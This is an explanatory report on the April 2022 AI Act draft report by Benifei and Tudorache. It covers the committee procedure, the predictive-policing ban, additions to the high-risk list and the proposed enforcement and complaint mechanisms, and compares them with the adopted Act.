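# The presentation of the AI Act draft report to the European Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees, 2022

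## What was the draft report, and how did it reach the two committees?

On 11 May 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, two members of the European Parliament (MEPs), presented their draft report on the EU's AI Act to a joint session of the Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees. The report consisted of 309 amendments to the bill, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a year earlier.

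### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published its bill on 21 April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, described it as the first attempt anywhere at a "horizontal" law on AI, meaning one law for all sectors. The Commission based the bill's rules on EU product safety law, the system behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Under that system, whoever puts a product on the market must first show that it meets set requirements.

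The bill regulated uses of AI more than the technology itself. For example, police could not use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. A school or a border post could use facial recognition once the system had passed an assessment. Those using software that only sorted faces into categories had to do little more than inform people.

The proposal sorted AI uses into four tiers of risk. Article 5 banned manipulating people with subliminal techniques, exploiting vulnerable groups such as people with disabilities, "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities, and the live police use just mentioned. The legal name for the technique police would use is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features.

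The second tier, high-risk AI, took up most of the bill. A system could land there in two ways. It might be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covered, such as a car or a medical device. Or it might serve a purpose on a list called Annex III, which had eight headings:

- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
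- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

High-risk systems would be legal, but their providers (the companies or bodies that develop them and put them on the market under their own name) would have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and register the systems in an EU database. Providers would assess most Annex III systems themselves, with an outside body needed only for biometric identification.

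The next tier down, which covered chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, carried only transparency duties. Everything else was free of new obligations. Tudorache later described the scheme as a pyramid in CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation at a Washington think tank, and put 80 to 90 percent of all AI in the unregulated bottom layer. That estimate helps to explain why so much of the later argument was about the lists of uses in each tier. Moving a use up a tier could make it costly or illegal, with fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover for the gravest breaches.

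### How a bill becomes EU law

The AI Act went through what the EU calls the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, must then agree on the same text. The May 2023 edition of the rules of procedure of the European Parliament (2023) lays out the Parliament's side of this roughly as follows:

1. A committee takes charge of the bill and appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its position. The other political groups name "shadow rapporteurs" to follow the file for them.
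2. The rapporteur presents a draft report, and other MEPs table amendments of their own.
3. The committee votes. It can also decide, by a majority of its members, to open negotiations, and the full Parliament votes on that decision if enough MEPs ask for it.
4. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team in "trilogues", three-way talks with the Council and the Commission.
5. A provisional deal goes back to the committee for a single yes-or-no vote and then to the full Parliament. If the Council approves the same text, it becomes law. If not, the bill goes to a second reading and, should that fail too, to a conciliation committee.

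In May 2022 the AI Act was at the second step of the legislative process. The draft report was not binding, and it still needed the approval of the whole Parliament before talks with the governments could start, according to MLex's *Predictive policing AI tools to face ban under EU Parliament draft report* (2022).

### Why two committees shared the file

The first step, deciding which committee would lead on the bill, took seven months. The Parliament initially gave the bill to its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), with Benifei as rapporteur, but other committees objected. In October 2021 Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the Parliament had not begun work because several committees disputed IMCO's sole leadership, and in November Madiega still listed IMCO as only the "provisional" lead. On the evening of 1 December, the leaders of the political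 groups split the lead between IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), as Table.Media's follow-up, also titled *AI regulation* (2021), reported the next day. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) later used the dispute as an example of what should not happen again.

The Parliament split the work between the two committees under its joint committee procedure, which was then Rule 58. The group leaders may use this procedure when a question is of major importance and falls "indissociably" within the remit of several committees. There was a reasonable case that the AI Act met the second condition, because it was based on two articles of the EU treaties. Article 114 concerns the internal market, which is IMCO's responsibility, and Article 16 concerns the protection of personal data, which is LIBE's. The Commission had used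 Article 16 only as the basis for the restrictions on live biometric identification by police. Benifei and Tudorache proposed in their second and third amendments to base the regulation on it more generally.

Under Rule 58, each committee keeps its own rapporteur, but the rapporteurs must write a single draft report. The committees debate it together, with both chairs presiding, and hold a joint vote. They can exercise the rights of a lead committee only when they act jointly.

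Three other committees had a smaller role as "associated" committees under the old Rule 57: industry (rapporteur Eva Maydell), culture (Marcel Kolaja) and legal affairs (Axel Voss). The lead committees had to accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote on matters within its exclusive remit. The environment and transport committees gave ordinary opinions, which did not carry this right.

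These rules have since changed. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), a reform that year moved the joint procedure to Rule 59 and abolished associated committees. Committees disputed the lead again when the Commission's amendments to the AI Act reached the Parliament in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that IMCO and LIBE would again share it.

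### The co-rapporteurs and what they wanted

The December 2021 decision gave the file two co-rapporteurs. Benifei, an Italian from the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), stayed on for IMCO. Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, became co-rapporteur for LIBE. He was already chairing the Parliament's committee on AI when the bill came out, and his first reaction to the bill was wary. Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021), published two weeks after the proposal, reported that he wanted MEPs to go through the "complex" text "line by line" so that it would not heavily burden innovators.

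Benifei and Tudorache set out their aims in January 2022 in a European Parliament press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Benifei wanted to protect citizens and consumers while stimulating innovation, especially in small firms and start-ups. He argued that people trust safe AI and that this trust leads to its adoption. Tudorache spoke of finding "the right balance" between stronger fundamental rights and Europe's competitiveness, and of a chance to set an example for the world.

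The two programmes were nearly the same for most of the bill, but the reasoning behind them differed. Benifei saw protection as a means to adoption, so the two goals supported each other, while Tudorache's "balance" implies that they sometimes conflict.

### Two meetings before the draft

IMCO and LIBE held their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022), list Anna Cavazzini as chair for IMCO and Juan Fernando López Aguilar as chair for LIBE. The one guest listed is Roberto Viola, head of the Commission department responsible for the bill. Viola presented the proposal and replied after fifteen MEPs had spoken. Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022) described two and a half hours in which MEPs confronted him with open questions and concerns.

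The second meeting, on 21 March, was a three-hour hearing of experts. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022) lists seven speakers:

- Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI
- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies
- Andrea Renda, senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank
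- Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley
- Lukas Klingholz of Bitkom, the German digital industry association
- Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups
- Kilian Gross, a head of unit in Viola's department

One of the seven speakers, Klingholz, came from an industry body. The MEPs who spoke after them included Maydell and Kolaja, rapporteurs of the associated committees. It is hard to tell how much the hearing shaped the draft, since the co-rapporteurs' text was due three weeks later. Before closing, the committees scheduled their next meeting for 11 May, from 9.00 to 10.10, which left seventy minutes to present and debate 309 amendments.

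### Publication, and a common mistake

The co-rapporteurs finished their text on 11 April, according to *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, the privacy association IAPP's summary of reporting by the news site Euractiv. The title page is dated 20 April. On 21 April the news outlet POLITICO Europe published a leaked copy, as EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* noted the same day. The official release must have followed soon after, because MLex carried the document that afternoon labelled "Official Statement". In its response, *EU Parliament's draft of AI Act*, the digital rights group Access Now complained of "almost a year of delays". The fight over committees accounts for more than half of that year.

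The draft report, published by the European Parliament (2022), is 161 pages long. Nearly all of it is in two columns, with the Commission's wording on the left and the proposed wording on the right, sometimes with a short justification underneath. The last three pages are an explanatory statement, the only part not put to a vote, in which the co-rapporteurs give their reasons in ordinary prose.

The first pages of the draft report contain a draft resolution, written in advance for the day when the full Parliament votes. In it, the Parliament "Adopts its position at first reading hereinafter set out" and instructs its President to forward that position to the other institutions. This is template wording, and the reference number beside it was still a row of zeros. The same words appear in the committees' final report, which the European Parliament (2023) published on 22 May 2023. CR-online's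 *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a post on a German legal site, took the wording literally and wrongly reported that the Parliament had adopted its position on 20 April. The file name may have added to the confusion, because it begins with "PR", the Parliament's code for a draft report. CR-online called the text a "PR", which most readers would take to mean a press release.

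A milder form of the error appears in *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*, by the criminal justice group Fair Trials. In April 2022 two committee members had made a proposal, but the committees had not yet supported it. Their vote was then scheduled for November 2022 but took place only in May 2023, with 84 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The Parliament did not adopt its first-reading position until 13 March 2024, in the resolution *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

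### Only what the two could agree on

The co-rapporteurs wrote in the explanatory statement that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree". It touched every main part of the bill, including the bans, the high-risk list and enforcement, but it left gaps. The largest was remote biometric identification. Benifei had publicly favoured a full ban in public spaces, but he and Tudorache could not agree, according to Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*, so they left the subject out. They also put off regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where companies can test new systems before selling them.

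*A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, objected that the draft left the biometric ban "as limited as before", and Access Now saw a missed opportunity. Both were right about the text, but the gap was weak evidence of where the Parliament was heading, because it showed only that the two rapporteurs had not yet agreed. EDRi interpreted the draft better. It noted that many of the shadow rapporteurs also wanted a full ban, and predicted a tougher position later.

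The joint procedure tends to produce drafts limited to what both rapporteurs accept, because two rapporteurs from different groups must sign one text and either can keep a point out by refusing it. The draft by Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari for the later revision of the AI Act also contained only what the two had been able to agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*.

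In both cases, other members' amendments introduced the contested points. The deadline for amendments to the 2022 draft was 18 May, a week after the presentation. Agence Europe's account of the 11 May meeting, *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, reported that several S&D members had already announced amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces.

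## Which uses of AI did the draft report ban, and which did it class as high-risk?

Benifei and Tudorache agreed to add one ban, on predictive policing, which means using AI to estimate who will offend, or where and when crimes will happen. They also agreed to add uses to the high-risk list, including life insurance, vote counting and novels written by AI. The adopted Act has a narrower ban and three of the seven main additions.

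### The ban on predictive policing

Amendment 76 would have added a point to Article 5 of the Commission's proposal, which lists prohibited practices. The new point would have banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess an individual's risk of offending or reoffending, and of systems that predict crimes by profiling a person or by assessing the personality traits, characteristics or past criminal behaviour of people or groups. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability, behaviour or movements.

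The Commission had classed the same uses as high-risk, in points 6(a) and 6(e) of its Annex III. Police forces could therefore have bought such systems if they met the high-risk requirements. Amendments 293 and 294 deleted both points because the draft report banned these uses under Article 5.

The co-rapporteurs gave their reasons in a new recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. They wrote that such systems violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence, and carry a particular risk of discrimination. Their explanatory statement mentions only the presumption of innocence. The choice of reason affects how far a ban should reach, because the presumption of innocence protects individuals from being treated as criminals without proof, while discrimination can also affect a whole neighbourhood.

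Amendment 76 would have banned police from using software that, for example, gives a 19-year-old man a burglary score of 8 out of 10 based on his age, his debts and two earlier arrests. It would probably still have allowed a program that uses the dates and addresses of past burglaries to forecast which streets will have break-ins next week, because that program doesn't assess individuals. This holds even if the man lives on one of those streets and finds more police outside his door. A lawyer could have argued that burglary records reflect the "past criminal behaviour" of a group, which the amendment did mention, but that argument is weak when the program holds only dates and addresses.

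Point 6(a) of the Commission's high-risk list also covered tools that estimate who is likely to become a victim of crime, such as software that ranks reports of domestic violence by danger. The co-rapporteurs deleted the whole point, but their ban covered only predictions about offenders. Tools that assess potential victims would therefore have been neither banned nor high-risk, which looks like an oversight. The ban also applied to every user, while the recital behind it mentioned only law enforcement authorities and those acting for them. Read literally, the amendment would also have barred a shop from scoring its customers as likely thieves, but it is unclear whether the co-rapporteurs intended that.

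### How the ban became narrower

The adopted version, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, bans selling or using an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime only if the prediction rests solely on profiling that person or on evaluating their personality and other traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts about a crime.

The EU AI Act's ban no longer covers past criminal behaviour or groups, both of which were in amendment 76. Point 6(d) of the Act's *Annex III* instead classes as high-risk police tools that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, and tools that assess the past criminal behaviour of people or groups. Point 6(a) returns tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime to the high-risk list.

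Recital 42 of the EU AI Act keeps the co-rapporteurs' main reason, the presumption of innocence, though their wording changed. It lists traits that cannot justify a prediction on their own, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Risk analysis that is not based on profiling individuals remains legal.

So the 19-year-old's score is illegal if the software derives it from his age and debts alone. If the software also uses his two arrests, it is less clear whether the score is illegal, and the system may only be high-risk. The ban in the adopted text still doesn't cover the street forecast, because it applies only to predictions about a person.

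The Commission has tried to clarify such cases in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and they are not binding, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, sets out the three conditions in the guidelines, all of which must hold at once:

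- Someone sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk of a person committing a crime.
- The assessment rests solely on profiling, on personality traits, or on both.

Risk scores built from historical data such as police records can meet the second condition, according to the law firm Freshfields. A police force therefore cannot avoid the ban just because its software uses crime data. The third condition is much harder to meet. A force that wants to keep a tool has an incentive to add another kind of evidence, and the courts will have to decide how much is enough to avoid the ban.

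### Seven additions to the high-risk list

The co-rapporteurs' additions to Annex III had mixed fortunes. The amendment numbers below belong to the draft report.

| Use of AI | Draft report, April 2022 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping children's development | High-risk (289) | Not on the list |
| Health and life insurance | High-risk for decisions on eligibility (291) | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing |
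| Emergency calls and patient triage | High-risk (292) | High-risk, in nearly the same words |
| Influencing votes | High-risk if done by or for parties, candidates or public authorities (295) | High-risk whoever does it |
| Counting ballots | High-risk (296) | Not on the list |
| AI-written text that passes as human | High-risk, with transparency duties (297) | Transparency duties |
| Deepfakes of real people | High-risk, with transparency duties (297) | Transparency duties, with a ban on some sexual deepfakes |

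Two of the three entries that survived were broader in the adopted text. The draft covered AI that decides, or helps decide, who is eligible for health or life insurance. An insurer that accepted everyone but charged sick people triple might have fallen outside it. The adopted entry covers pricing, so it applies to that insurer too.

The entry on elections changed in a similar way. The co-rapporteurs argued that AI used to influence votes could affect "the very functioning of our democracy" because it reaches so many people. Their wording would not have covered a wealthy donor acting alone, but the adopted entry applies to anyone and includes referendums. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

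The Commission's list of high-risk uses already included software for dispatching firefighters and ambulances. The co-rapporteurs added software that dispatches police, evaluates and classifies emergency calls, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The adopted Act includes all of these uses.

The entry on children was the most ambitious of those left out of the adopted Act. Amendment 289 covered any system intended for use by children in ways that significantly affect their personal development, including their "cognitive or emotional development", so it could have reached a companion app on a child's own phone. Amendment 288 covered school software that sets learning objectives or hands out personalised tasks. The adopted Annex III keeps part of Amendment 288 by listing systems that evaluate learning outcomes in educational institutions, including when the results steer a student's learning.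 A tutoring program used in a classroom can therefore be high-risk, but Annex III does not list companion apps that children use at home.

In Amendment 290, the co-rapporteurs also removed the Commission's exemption for small providers that built credit-scoring systems for their own use. They reasoned that a biased score can harm the person who gets it, however few people the system assesses. The adopted Act has no such exemption either, although it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud.

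### Synthetic text and deepfakes

Amendment 297 put AI-written text and deepfakes under a new ninth heading, "Other applications". The text entry covered "complex text content" that a system generates from limited human input and that would falsely appear to be authentic human work. The examples were news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles. The deepfake entry covered audio or video that resembles existing people, significantly distorts what happened and would pass as authentic. The co-rapporteurs wanted both transparency duties and the full high-risk requirements to apply to each entry, because of the potential for deception.

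The case for a high-risk classification was stronger for deepfakes of real people, which have identifiable victims, than for text. A program that helps to write novels usually harms no identifiable person, yet its maker would have needed the same risk management and documentation as the maker of software that filters job applicants. Seven months after the draft, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write everything on the co-rapporteurs' list of examples. If read broadly, the entry could have put a large share of everyday writing software in the high-risk tier.

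Lawmakers chose to require disclosure instead. Under Article 50 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Those who use AI to write text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must do the same, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

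The law has since become stricter on one kind of deepfake than the co-rapporteurs proposed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, added two bans to Article 5 of the Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover tools made for the purpose, and also general image generators whose providers have not put reasonable safeguards in place, if such output is foreseeable and reproducible.

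### "Not undesirable"

Benifei and Tudorache wrote that high-risk systems are not prohibited, "nor are they to be seen as undesirable", and that meeting the requirements would make them more trustworthy and more likely to succeed on the European market. Benifei had argued earlier that trust leads to adoption, and here the two applied that argument to particular products.

The co-rapporteurs' argument about trust is plausible for a hospital choosing between two triage systems, which it cannot easily test itself, but less plausible for a novelist choosing writing software. Preparing for the high-risk rules has also been expensive. In the omnibus, lawmakers cited a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which they attributed to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that oversee and assess systems. That does not refute the co-rapporteurs, because nobody has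 yet seen the market with the rules in force, but it does show that the costs come before any gain in trust.

### Who can add to the list

A fixed list of uses goes out of date, so Article 7 of the Commission's proposal allowed the Commission to extend the list in Annex III by "delegated act". The Commission adopts such an act by itself, under a power granted by law, but the Parliament or the Council can block it. Any new use had to belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

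Amendments 78 to 80 would have let the Commission add whole new areas to the high-risk list. They would also have let it act on threats to the EU's founding values, as well as threats to health, safety or fundamental rights. In return, amendments 82 to 89 would have required the Commission, before acting, to consider foreseeable misuse and disproportionate effects on particular groups, hold public consultations, publish a detailed report and consult the AI Board, the EU body of national representatives.

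A reasonable objection to giving the Commission this power is that choosing which areas of life to regulate is a political decision, normally made by the Parliament and the governments. But the AI Act took more than three years to pass, and a new use of AI can spread much faster than that.

The lawmakers agreed with the objection. Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to add or modify uses only within the listed areas. Among the entries that lawmakers dropped, ballot counting fits under the existing heading on democratic processes, so the Commission could restore it by itself if it judged the risk high enough, but a companion app for children at home fits none of the eight headings, and adding it would probably require a new law.

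The European Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until 2 August 2028, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly check of the lists. For that check, the Commission asked member states whether the uses in Annex III needed changing. Many, including seven that replied in writing, saw no need for changes and generally thought it was too early to judge rules that did not yet apply.

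### What civil society groups found missing

In November 2021, 123 organisations had signed a statement with nine recommendations for the AI Act. Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint statement, measured the draft against them and linked to more detailed papers from Access Now, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch. The groups welcomed the change to Article 7, most of the additions to Annex III and the ban on predicting individuals' crimes. Their main objections to the bans and the list were these:

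- **Place-based prediction.** The ban would "arguably" not cover forecasts about neighbourhoods.
- **Emotion recognition and other biometrics.** The co-rapporteurs had widened the definitions to include signals such as facial expressions, pulse and gait, but had banned nothing new. The groups wanted to prohibit emotion recognition, the sorting of people in public places by their bodily features, and systems that infer character, politics or religion from the body. They also wanted a full ban on remote biometric identification in public.
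- **Migration.** There was no ban on AI lie detectors, on risk profiles of migrants or on forecasts used to stop people from travelling, and no new migration uses in Annex III. The EU's large migration databases remained exempt.
- **Closed lists.** The Commission could update Annex III by delegated act, but not the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in what was then Article 52.

The co-rapporteurs explained that their draft left out whatever they had not yet agreed on, so an omission was not a rejection. This accounts fairly well for the omissions on emotion recognition and migration, but not on place-based prediction, because the co-rapporteurs had taken up prediction and written a ban. They most likely carried that omission over from the Commission's proposal. Amendment 76 repeats nearly word for word the two points that they deleted from the Commission's Annex III, and those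 points were about people, not places.

Fair Trials and its allies had a strong argument about discrimination. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so forecasts based on those records send them back to the same streets. The groups' other argument, that such forecasts undermine the presumption of innocence "on a collective basis", is harder to accept, since extra patrols do not treat any particular resident as guilty.

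The adopted Act met some of the groups' demands. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists it as high-risk elsewhere. Lie detectors and risk assessments of migrants are legal but high-risk, and Annex III also includes systems that identify people in border control. Place-based forecasts are still not banned.

The Commission still can't change the list of bans without a new law. That seems right, because a ban is a much heavier intervention than a set of requirements. Passing a new law can also be quick. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and the law with the two new bans was signed the following July.

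### When the high-risk rules apply

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and postponed them. The lawmakers' reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Guidance on which systems count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), had gone out for consultation only in May. The European Union timetable is now as follows:

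- **2 February 2025:** the original bans, including the one on crime prediction
- **2 December 2026:** the two new bans, and the end of a grace period for marking the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III
- **2 August 2028:** the high-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already covers
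- **2 August 2030:** the deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Most other systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The insurance entry that the co-rapporteurs proposed in April 2022 will first take effect in December 2027, and an insurer whose pricing system is already running by then can keep it as long as the design stays essentially the same.

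## How would the draft report have enforced the law?

The Commission's proposal left most enforcement to national authorities. Benifei and Tudorache wanted the Commission to be able to take over cross-border cases, and people harmed by AI to have a right to complain. The adopted Act has a weaker right to complain. It gives the Commission strong powers, but mainly over general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots.

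### How breaches would come to light

People often do not know that an AI system has affected them. A man whose bank refuses him a loan, for example, does not see the software that scored him. Amendment 145 of the European Parliament's draft report would have required users, meaning organisations and professionals that use AI systems, to tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. Users would not have had to give reasons.

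The Commission had proposed a public database in which only providers would have to register high-risk systems. A resident could have learned from it that a program for assessing benefit claims existed, but not that the local council used it. Amendments 172 and 309 would have required public bodies to register too, before using a high-risk system, and to describe the outcomes they sought and summarise their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch welcomed this but objected that private companies would not have to register their use. The bank would have had to tell its customer about the software, but a journalist could not have looked up which other banks used it.

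The third source of information was incident reports. Under the Commission's proposal, providers had to report serious incidents, and malfunctions that breached fundamental rights law, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Amendment 228 cut this to 72 hours, to match the deadline in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Amendment 227 extended the duty to users, who may notice a fault before the provider does.

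The shorter deadline would often have forced companies to report before they knew whether the AI had caused the problem. Early reporting seems worthwhile when a hospital's triage software is sorting emergency patients wrongly, but less so for a suspected bias that takes weeks of statistical analysis to confirm. The Act that was later adopted generally allows 15 days, but only ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a term from the draft report.

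The adopted Act also kept the requirements to notify individuals and to register use by public bodies. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public part of the database.

### One lead authority per country, and an independent AI Board

The draft report required each member state to name a single national supervisory authority within three months of the law's entry into force. This authority would lead any others the country appointed, work closely with the data protection authority and take no instructions from outside.

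In a case involving several countries, Article 59a of the draft would have made one national authority the lead, namely the authority in the country where "the provider or the user" was established. That wording fails in an ordinary case, such as when a provider in Austria has users in Poland, because both countries' authorities would qualify.

Authorities that seriously disagreed would have taken the matter to the AI Board, which would have had three months to issue a recommendation. Article 59a did not oblige them to follow it, although the co-rapporteurs' explanatory statement called the Board a place for "arbitration", which normally ends in a binding decision.

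Under the Commission's proposal, the Commission would have chaired the Board, set its agenda and approved its rules of procedure. The co-rapporteurs' draft would have made the Board independent. Its voting members, one per country, would have elected a chair from among themselves for a three-year term, renewable once. The Board would also have consulted industry, civil society and academics twice a year and published an annual report on incidents, misuse and fines.

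An independent chair mattered more in the draft than in the Commission's proposal because the draft would have let the Board recommend that the Commission open a case. A Board chaired by the Commission could hardly have pressed it to act. The Commission would still have provided the Board's administrative and analytical support, which would have limited the Board's independence.

The committees went further in 2023. According to the Parliament's summary of their final report, they wanted a separate EU body in Brussels, the European Artificial Intelligence Office, accountable to the Parliament and the Council. The AI Office in the adopted Act is part of the Commission instead. A representative of a member state chairs the Board, as the co-rapporteurs wanted, while the AI Office provides its secretariat and prepares its agenda.

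### When the Commission could take over

Article 68a of the draft allowed the Commission to open proceedings, on its own initiative or on the Board's recommendation, in any of three situations:

- **Widespread infringement.** The Commission or the Board had sufficient reason to believe that a breach was harming people in several countries. This meant at least two countries other than the one where the breach originated or the company was based, or at least three countries if the same operator was committing the same kind of breach in each.
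- **Risk to 45 million people.** An AI system presented a risk that affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million EU citizens, about a tenth of the population.
- **Inaction.** Someone suspected a system of breaking the rules in two or more countries, and the national authorities there had done nothing.

The co-rapporteurs took the idea of a widespread infringement from a 2017 regulation on consumer protection and modelled the overall mechanism on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They wanted to avoid "enforcement problems" seen in other systems. They did not name those systems, but they probably had the GDPR in mind. Under the GDPR, the authority in a company's home country leads on cross-border cases, and critics have often complained that some of these authorities are slow.

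The Commission could have stepped in on grounds of inaction only if the national authorities had not taken "any action", so a single letter from an authority to the company might have kept it out. The co-rapporteurs also contradicted themselves on how many member states the inaction had to concern. Their explanatory statement required at least three, but Article 68a and its recital required only two. The article would have prevailed, because the explanatory statement would not have become part of the law.

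The 45 million trigger required a risk but not a breach, yet Article 68g required the Commission to close an investigation if it found no breach. The Commission could therefore have investigated a lawful system used across Europe, confirmed that it was dangerous, and still have had to drop the case. National authorities, by contrast, could act against lawful systems that presented a risk under Article 67 of the Commission's proposal.

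### What the Commission could do

Once the Commission opened proceedings, national authorities would have had to hand over their files and stop investigating the company, except for work the Commission asked them to do. The co-rapporteurs wanted to prevent duplication and double punishment.

The Commission could then demand information, with a deadline of no more than 15 days, and interview anyone who consented. Its officials could enter premises unannounced, copy records, test datasets and algorithms, reverse-engineer the system and ask for its source code. If there was an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission could order temporary measures before it finished investigating.

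Before finding a breach, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and explain what it planned to do. If it then found a breach, it would order the company to comply within a reasonable time. If the company did not, the Commission could restrict or ban the system's sale or use. It would also have to publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

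Amendment 280 set fines of up to 2 percent of annual turnover for companies that obstructed an investigation, for example by refusing an inspection or missing a deadline set in a formal decision. Amendment 279 covered fines for breaking the AI Act's main rules, but it had a serious gap because it allowed the Commission to fine only "providers and users of high-risk AI systems".

For example, the co-rapporteurs had banned predictive policing and removed it from the high-risk list, so the Commission could have ordered a company to stop selling such software but could not have fined it for doing so. National authorities would have lost the power to act on their own once the Commission opened the case, so the Commission would have had to ask one of them to impose the fine. The gap was probably an accident, because the recital on the Commission's fines does not limit them to high-risk systems.

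The draft report shows other signs of haste. Article 68a refers to an Article 67e, and amendment 279 refers to a "Chapter 4", neither of which exists. Several references to the articles after 68f are one letter too high, as if the drafters had deleted an article and forgotten to update the references. Lawyers could easily have fixed these errors.

Under the Commission's proposal, a country had three months to object to another country's measure against an AI system, and the Commission had to settle the matter within nine months of the original notification. The co-rapporteurs' Amendment 248 would have cut the nine months to three but left the time for objections unchanged. If a government had objected on the last day, the Commission would have had no time to decide.

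### The right to complain

Article 68j of the draft gave people affected by an AI system, alone or in groups, a right to complain to a national authority if they thought the system had breached their health, safety or fundamental rights. They could complain where they lived, where they worked or where the alleged breach took place. The authority had to hear them, send a first reply within three months and decide within six. Under Article 68k, they could go to court if the authority missed these deadlines, or if they disagreed with a binding decision that concerned them.

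Deadlines enforceable in court would have made it hard for an authority to ignore a complaint. But the co-rapporteurs promised more in the recitals than they provided in the articles. Recital 84b stated that people should receive compensation for direct damage caused by a breach, but no article in the chapter on remedies created a right to it. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a right on its own. The same recital extended the right to complain to "legal persons", such as companies and associations, while Article 68j covered only natural persons. Under that article, a trade union could not have complained in its own name about software that its members' employer used.

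### An example: a hiring tool in four countries

Suppose an Austrian company with a worldwide turnover of €800 million sells software that ranks job applicants. Employers in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain use it. The rules for high-risk systems require the company to check its training data for bias, but it never did. As a result, the software marks down applicants with career gaps and so rejects many mothers.

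If employers in Poland and Germany and a public hospital in Spain all used the same AI software to rank job applicants, the draft report would have allowed problems to come to light in several ways. The Polish employer would have had to tell applicants that it used AI, and a rejected applicant could have complained to the Polish authority, which would have had three months to reply. A journalist could have found the Spanish hospital's use of the software in the EU database. If the German employer noticed that the software ranked hardly any women highly, it would have had to report this within 72 hours.

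The four authorities exchange information with the Austrian authority, which expects to lead because the provider is based in Austria. The Polish authority could also claim the lead because the employer in Warsaw is a user. If the Austrian authority sees no breach, the Board can recommend a solution within three months, but the authority can disregard it.

The Commission doesn't have to wait for the Board. The suspected breach affects people in four countries other than Austria, so it can count as a widespread infringement. The Commission opens proceedings, and the Polish authority has to stop investigating. But the Polish authority must still decide the woman's complaint within six months, and the draft did not explain how it could do so without investigating.

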